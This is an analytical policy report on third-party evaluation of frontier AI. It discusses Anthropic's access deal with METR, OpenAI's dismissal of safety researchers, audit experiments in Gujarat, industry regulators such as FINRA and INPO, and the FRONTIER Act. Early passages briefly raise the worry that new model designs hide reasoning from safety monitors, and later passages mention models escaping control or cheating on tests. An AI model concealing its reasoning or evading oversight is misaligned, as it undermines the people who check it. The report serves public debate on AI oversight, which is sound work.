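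Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Unlike a bank, which can't choose or remove its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay.

Excluding model architecture may also matter. Some researchers fear that new designs will let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Safety staff would then lose one of their best ways of noticing bad intentions. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its designs secret, but an evaluator that can't see them may struggle to judge how long monitoring written reasoning will work.

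Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters published the story after Anthropic's apparent change, so the publicity can't explain it. Evaluators may have bargained well, since Anthropic needed a credible evaluator to keep a very public promise.

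Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). This requirement would not exclude every conflict of interest, since another of its evaluators, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which has commercial ties to several developers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

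Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had argued for more cooperation with outside safety groups and for keeping models' reasoning visible.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's Hugging Face report. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt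 denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and the three deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a significant breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

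Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

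Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and it could have evidence that would change most people's minds. But even if all three deserved to lose their jobs, their former colleagues don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, so they can't be sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on contact with auditors. OpenAI's list of approved interviewees is one such rule. It protects the people on the list but may discourage everyone else from speaking.

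### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the best experimental evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

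For two years the researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 stayed under the old system. Each plant in the new system got an auditor chosen at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so plants couldn't reward them for favorable results. Technical staff then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

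Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that real emissions would be unlikely to produce. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

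The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator was most likely to penalise extreme violations.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements, or how much paying auditors from a central pool would have achieved without either. The problem in Gujarat was also cruder than the one in AI. Many auditors there were reporting false numbers, and nobody has shown that METR or Apollo does this. The experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt audits, but weaker evidence that changing it would fix evaluations whose main defect is limited access.

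### Why AI would be harder

A second inspector in Gujarat could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator could rerun a test and get a very different answer for defensible reasons. An official checking the work could catch an invented score, but would find it harder to say that an evaluator had tried too little to bring out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody has a true value to compare their estimates with.

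Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment useful. AI has few evaluators, and they specialise. If only one organisation can assess virology risks well, a lottery would either pick it or pick a worse one. People who work for evaluators and developers also know each other. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. People who used to work for developers often make the best evaluators, so a rule against hiring them would exclude a lot of expertise.

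Secrecy makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Someone who takes a chimney reading learns little that a competitor could use, but an evaluator who spends months inside an AI company learns a great deal. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If five developers each wanted a separate team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, a single kind of assessment would require 30 people.

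The plants in Gujarat also faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could punish them. Without an agreed limit for AI, even an honest report may have no effect on a release.

### Assigning evaluators and pooling fees

In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance. The panel suggests California consider having state officials assign evaluators instead of letting developers hire them. It also wants the state to license evaluators and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise.

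If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not shop for a convenient method, and an evaluator with a harsh finding would have less reason to fear losing work. But officials would have to know which evaluator suits which model, and they might choose for political reasons. Curi reports that some White House officials already consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A new governor could replace one favoured group with another. A poorly matched evaluator could also delay a release or miss a danger that the developer's own choice would have found.

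Even if the state assigned the evaluator, the developer could still give that evaluator very little access. To prevent this, the state would also have to require a minimum level of access, including interviews that the developer does not arrange.

With pooled funding, an evaluator's income would no longer depend directly on satisfying the developer. California's panel proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, so developers would still pay their evaluators directly. The state could collect money for evaluations in a similar way. Someone would then have to set the budget, and developers would lobby to keep it small. A fixed fee also gives an evaluator little reason to do more than the minimum. Gujarat dealt with this by checking the auditors' work, but smoke emissions are much easier to check than a model's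 behaviour.

Philanthropy can also fund evaluators without developers' money, but it gives donors influence over which dangers evaluators study. A compulsory levy would avoid donors' influence, but legislators who disliked the results could cut it.

### Protecting publication

Dario Amodei has said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". More than 200 researchers went further in an open letter reported by RBC-Ukraine, asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from company retaliation.

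Complete freedom to publish would sometimes be dangerous. A report might explain how to remove a model's safeguards, describe an unfixed software flaw, or reveal a training method to a less careful rival. Developers who expected this would hide more from evaluators, so a stronger right to publish could leave evaluators with less to report. A workable rule would have to list in advance what a developer may remove and let the evaluator say publicly that it disagrees, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does. An official with access to the full report could then settle disputes over redactions, if the state could find someone qualified whom the developer trusted with its secrets.

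*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets, but outsiders have to trust that someone who read the full version will act on it. Staff may also need protection. California's panel wants to extend the state's whistleblower law to contractors and former employees, who could then report a finding that a developer had kept out of a public report. However, this may make it harder for companies to punish people who leak actual trade secrets.

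### Grading how much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

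A grade would reduce the confusion about "independent evaluation", because readers could distinguish a few days of testing from months of access to training records. It would not show whether the model was safe. A thorough audit could earn a high grade even if it found the model dangerous, and the developer might mention only the grade in its advertising.

Higher levels would also take more staff time, require more security and delay releases longer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe the first as the peak of current practice, so making it a legal minimum would require most developers to do what the best already do. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain work if governments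 adopted it. They are also among the few people who know what evaluators need.

Someone would still have to decide which level each developer must meet and when a change to a model invalidates an earlier audit. If developers made those decisions, they could choose a level they already meet. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with the government giving final approval to the standards.

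## Industry authorities and licensed verifiers

Even if a state assigned evaluators and guaranteed them access, someone would still have to write the tests they use. Two ways of assigning that job gained support in 2026. In one, developers set up an authority that writes tests and applies them to its members. In the other, a government licenses private organisations to judge developers, and each organisation proposes its own methods.

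### The brokers' regulator as a model

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which benchmark scores make a model "frontier-class" and test such models for dangerous abilities and deception. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, at first writing them in consultation with developers and later building secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass.

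Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were effective. He also wants developers to share models "up to 30 days before release". This sets no minimum, so a developer that shared a model four days before release would still comply. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

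FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the American public to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm loses most of its business. FINRA must file each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which asks the public for comments and can reject it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules and hear appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

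Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was legally voluntary when it began in 1939, but few dealers could afford to stay out because the law let members refuse trade discounts to outsiders. Membership became compulsory in 1983, when Congress abolished the alternative of direct supervision by the SEC.

Several federal commissions supervise self-regulatory organisations. The SEC oversees those for securities firms, and other commissions oversee similar bodies for futures trading and the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) leaves out these other commissions when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. In each case Congress first passed a statute, and it would probably have to pass another to make AI developers join such a body, since the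 SEC's authority covers securities firms.

### An authority without a supervisor

The White House considered a version of Hassabis's idea in July, with the Treasury Secretary involved. Citing The Information, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight. OpenAI had confirmed their joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

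In late September the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a tentative name, was still at the planning stage. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers had not been made public.

The reported plan therefore copies FINRA's functions without the law that supports them. No developer would have to join, and a member that disliked a result could leave. If five developers split a $500 million budget equally, one that objected to a harsh finding could threaten to withdraw its $100 million. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and none can leave without giving up its business with the public.

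The authority would also have no official who could reject a weak rule. If its members agreed to treat a model's refusal to do a task as proof that it lacks the ability, outsiders could criticise the rule but could not appeal to anyone. The board might have strong public members, as FINRA's does, but the companies would have chosen to include them and could reverse that choice.

Still, the authority could do some good. Three developers would be easier to compare if they scored refusals and cheating in the same way. A common incident report might have spread the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw before the Hugging Face attack. The companies first asked for a federal supervisor, which is some evidence that they were not simply trying to avoid one.

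### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

Public regulators supervised NASD for more than half a century, and its members still overcharged investors. NASD ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. A dealer quotes a lower price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s, quotes for most shares moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

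William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks for *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If every quote falls on an even eighth, the spread can't be smaller than 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, twice what they would lose with a spread of one eighth of a dollar. Stocks of similar price and size regularly traded at odd eighths on the New York Stock Exchange, so a general preference for round numbers was a poor explanation.

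Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, before the journal had published them. Within a day or two, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and several other well-known shares began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half.

The SEC reported in 1996, after its own investigation, that dealers had followed a pricing convention and harassed colleagues who broke it. It also found that dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had known of signs of this conduct for years without acting properly on them. Under the settlement, NASD promised to spend $100 million more on supervision over five years. It also moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary and gave the public more seats on its boards.

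The SEC had the power to make these changes, but it was two academics who discovered the problem, using price records that anyone could buy. AI developers could drift into a similar convention without a meeting or a written agreement. For instance, they could all test with modest tools that keep their scores low. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice, because developers choose which results to publish and seldom report them in the same form. The authority would help here if it made members publish their raw results, whatever it did about standards.

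### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster later recommended INPO as a partial model for oil drilling. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but company heads learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

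*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dealt with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives left. INPO had found the problem before the shutdown, but its criticism carried far more weight after a public regulator closed the plant.

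Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry in the decades after INPO's founding, but the regulator also became stricter and operators gained experience, so the decline can't all be credited to INPO. INPO has also missed serious problems. Both it and federal inspectors failed to notice that acid was eating through the steel on top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone through about six inches of steel and left only a thin inner lining.

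Each nuclear operator feared that another's accident would turn the public against all of them, as Rees's title suggests. AI developers have some of this fear, and events in the summer of 2026 probably increased it. But the utilities that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could teach each other to run reactors without losing customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A developer that showed a rival's staff its training methods would give away part of its advantage, and reviewers on loan from a competitor might welcome a finding that delayed a release.

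If an AI authority copied INPO's confidentiality, companies might admit more to their peers, but the public would have to trust a regulator to act on undisclosed problems. The nuclear regulator has inspectors at every plant and can shut plants down. The planned AI authority would have no comparable federal regulator to work with.

### A market for regulators

In the second design, private organisations do the testing and the government supervises them. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts on California's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Developers must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete for customers, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to test. The government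 can revoke the licence of a regulator whose methods fail.

This approach suits products that fail often enough for the failures to be counted. If the required outcome were fewer than one serious crash per 10 million miles of automated driving, officials could see within months which regulator's clients were missing it. Legislators who want to apply the idea to AI catastrophes have to rely on someone's judgement of the risk instead of a crash rate.

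Early versions of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate such organisations. A developer whose model one of them had certified would have gained a safe harbour, or legal protection, in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Supporters expected this to attract developers to a voluntary scheme. But it would also have given developers more reason to choose a lenient verifier, since an easily obtained certificate would still have helped them in court. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of misconduct.

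Under HB 628, a bill in the Ohio Legislature, an organisation applying to the state's attorney general for a licence would propose its own definition of "acceptable levels of mitigation" for each risk it wants to verify. If the state licensed two applicants with different definitions, a developer could choose between testers that require different levels of safety.

### Who decides what is acceptable under the FRONTIER Act

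The most developed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, if a frontier model materially contributes in one of several ways, such as helping to build a weapon or escaping control. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier.

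Congress would define "acceptable" in the statute. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

This standard is looser than the Hand formula in at least one respect. In the earlier example, a $2 million test lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Negligence law would require the test because it averts $8 million in expected harm. But if the model's expected benefits are worth $1 billion, the expected harm without the test is $10 million, a hundredth of the benefits, so the precautions are already acceptable under the bill. A very useful model could pass even if its developer had left out cheap precautions. The definition also allows more popular models to pose more risk, and it doesn't distinguish between the customers and shareholders who receive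 the benefits and the bystanders who may bear the harm.

People outside Congress would make most of the remaining decisions. An organisation that wants a licence to verify developers would propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether every element of the plan is adequate, and could consult expert panels. A developer would then pick a licensed verifier, which would examine the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards and report at least every six months.

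The bill would fix some weaknesses in the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The verifier would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access. It would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before an official saw it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements.

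The bill is weakest on what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The verifier then gives its opinion of that reply, and the developer has to send the opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the verifier's findings. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but none of the fines in this part of the bill applies to a developer that responds on time and leaves the problem in place. Much would depend on the regulations the Under Secretary would have to write on when corrective action is mandatory.

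If the verifier believes the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days in most cases and later for renewable periods of 90 days. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day and lead to prison. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending," so the Secretary might act on a slow danger or wait for an attack, depending on how willing they are to intervene. The Secretary is a political appointee of the President and need not follow the Under Secretary's advice, so in the hardest cases the appointee would decide how much risk is too much.

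### Which state laws would survive

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. At least for catastrophic risks, the clause would also block most state schemes for licensing or assigning evaluators, including the one California's panel suggested in November.

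States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so negligence claims and probably California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could continue. States could also protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The bill contains no safe harbour for developers, so a clean report would not prevent a lawsuit, though a judge might well treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

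Replacing the state laws may weaken regulation in some ways, but the federal bill also requires yearly compliance audits, which SB 53 lacks, and the verifiers' assessments. The risk for the public is that states could no longer act if the federal system worked badly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft limited the ban on state laws to three years. The bill that followed set no time limit.

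The clause may not last. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

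Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce her bill in 2027. At a panel on 1 December, neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company is backing compulsory outside audits of its own safety measures while helping to plan an authority that would certify auditors. If the audit requirement and the authority both existed, the Under Secretary could accept the authority's certificates as proof of an auditor's competence, which would give the companies some influence over who may audit them.

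### Where the White House accord fits

Six companies also promised outside evaluation under the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and does not require them to use the same test or a licensed evaluator. The table compares the accord with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Must firms take part? | Who approves the rules or tests? | What can happen to a firm that falls short? |
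|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, if they trade with the public | The SEC | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| INPO | Not by law, but every operator has joined | The operators, alongside the federal regulator's own rules | Pressure from other operators and higher premiums; the regulator can close the plant |
| Planned Standards Authority | No | The member companies, as far as the plan is known | Not yet settled |
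| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, for the largest developers | The Under Secretary approves each verifier's methods | Fines for obstructing the assessment; an order to stop if the danger is imminent |
| White House accord | No | Nobody outside the company and its evaluator | No set penalty |

The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that told customers it had an independent auditor and then quietly dropped the auditor might face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. An authority could also provide common tests for the six auditors to apply. Without such an authority, each company could honour its promise with a review that nobody could compare with the others.

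### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded authority to credit-rating agencies, which rated mortgage securities for the banks that issued them. A bank could choose whichever agency gave the best rating, and many securities with top ratings collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits competing verifiers even better, because a developer with only one authority can't switch to a more lenient one.

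Supporters of licensing can answer that the rating agencies kept their official status, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to put any problems it found in writing.

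The threat is weaker if officials learn that a verifier was lenient only after a disaster. Suppose each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster under a strict verifier and a 1 in 200 chance under a lenient one. If each verifier handles ten releases a year, the lenient one would go 20 years on average between disasters. To catch it sooner, officials would have to repeat its tests, which the bill allows but does not require.

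Victims would also have little chance of suing a lenient verifier. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of that. The boiler insurers, by contrast, had to pay when they missed a crack. The immunity is defensible, since a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a billion-dollar claim and might refuse the work. But Congress could instead have capped a verifier's liability at, say, several years of its fees, which would still have given it a financial reason to be careful.

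Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations suggest keeping AI companies' money out of the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and letting the companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. Developers could still influence how well a test runs, but they would have less say in what counts as passing.

### Small developers and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His complaint applies most strongly to the planned Standards Authority, because three large companies would write standards that customers and governments might then expect every developer to meet. If the authority assumed that a developer monitors every user, for example, no open-weight model could comply.

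Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for the largest spenders. These limits spare most small companies the cost of verification, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and spending but could not lower them, so if training became cheaper, Congress would have to change the law to cover such a company.

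Antitrust law limits agreements among competitors but generally allows them to share safety tests. An agreement to delay products is legally riskier because it leaves customers with less choice, yet Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes might coordinate a slowdown among developers. An authority would run a similar risk if it punished non-members, as NASD's members once did by refusing them discounts.

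Public supervision can reduce that risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An AI authority with no federal supervisor could not use that defence. The companies might therefore follow their lawyers' advice and avoid the most demanding standards, even if they sincerely cared about safety. Congress could exempt specific kinds of cooperation, but legislators would first have to be confident that they could distinguish an agreement to pause for safety from a cartel.

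### A government too weak to supervise

Both designs are attractive partly because the government lacks expertise, but a supervisor without expertise can't tell a good private test from a bad one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations and would then have to judge plans submitted by the few people who know the subject well. Developers would pay fees to cover their registration, but the bill has no similar fee for supervising verifiers, so that work would depend on Congress's yearly budget.

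Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the December panel that legislators must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. An Under Secretary short of staff might take that suggestion. Companies that had sent engineers to ISO's committees early would then have shaped the methods that verifiers propose and the government approves, without lobbying the Under Secretary.

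A private verifier can at least pay more than a government department, and officials can spot-check its work with fewer people than they would need to do all the testing themselves. Outsiders could help too, because the bill requires developers to publish their risk assessments and the results, partly in machine-readable form, though developers could redact trade secrets and security details. With enough of that data, academics might notice if every developer's scores fell just short of an alarm level.
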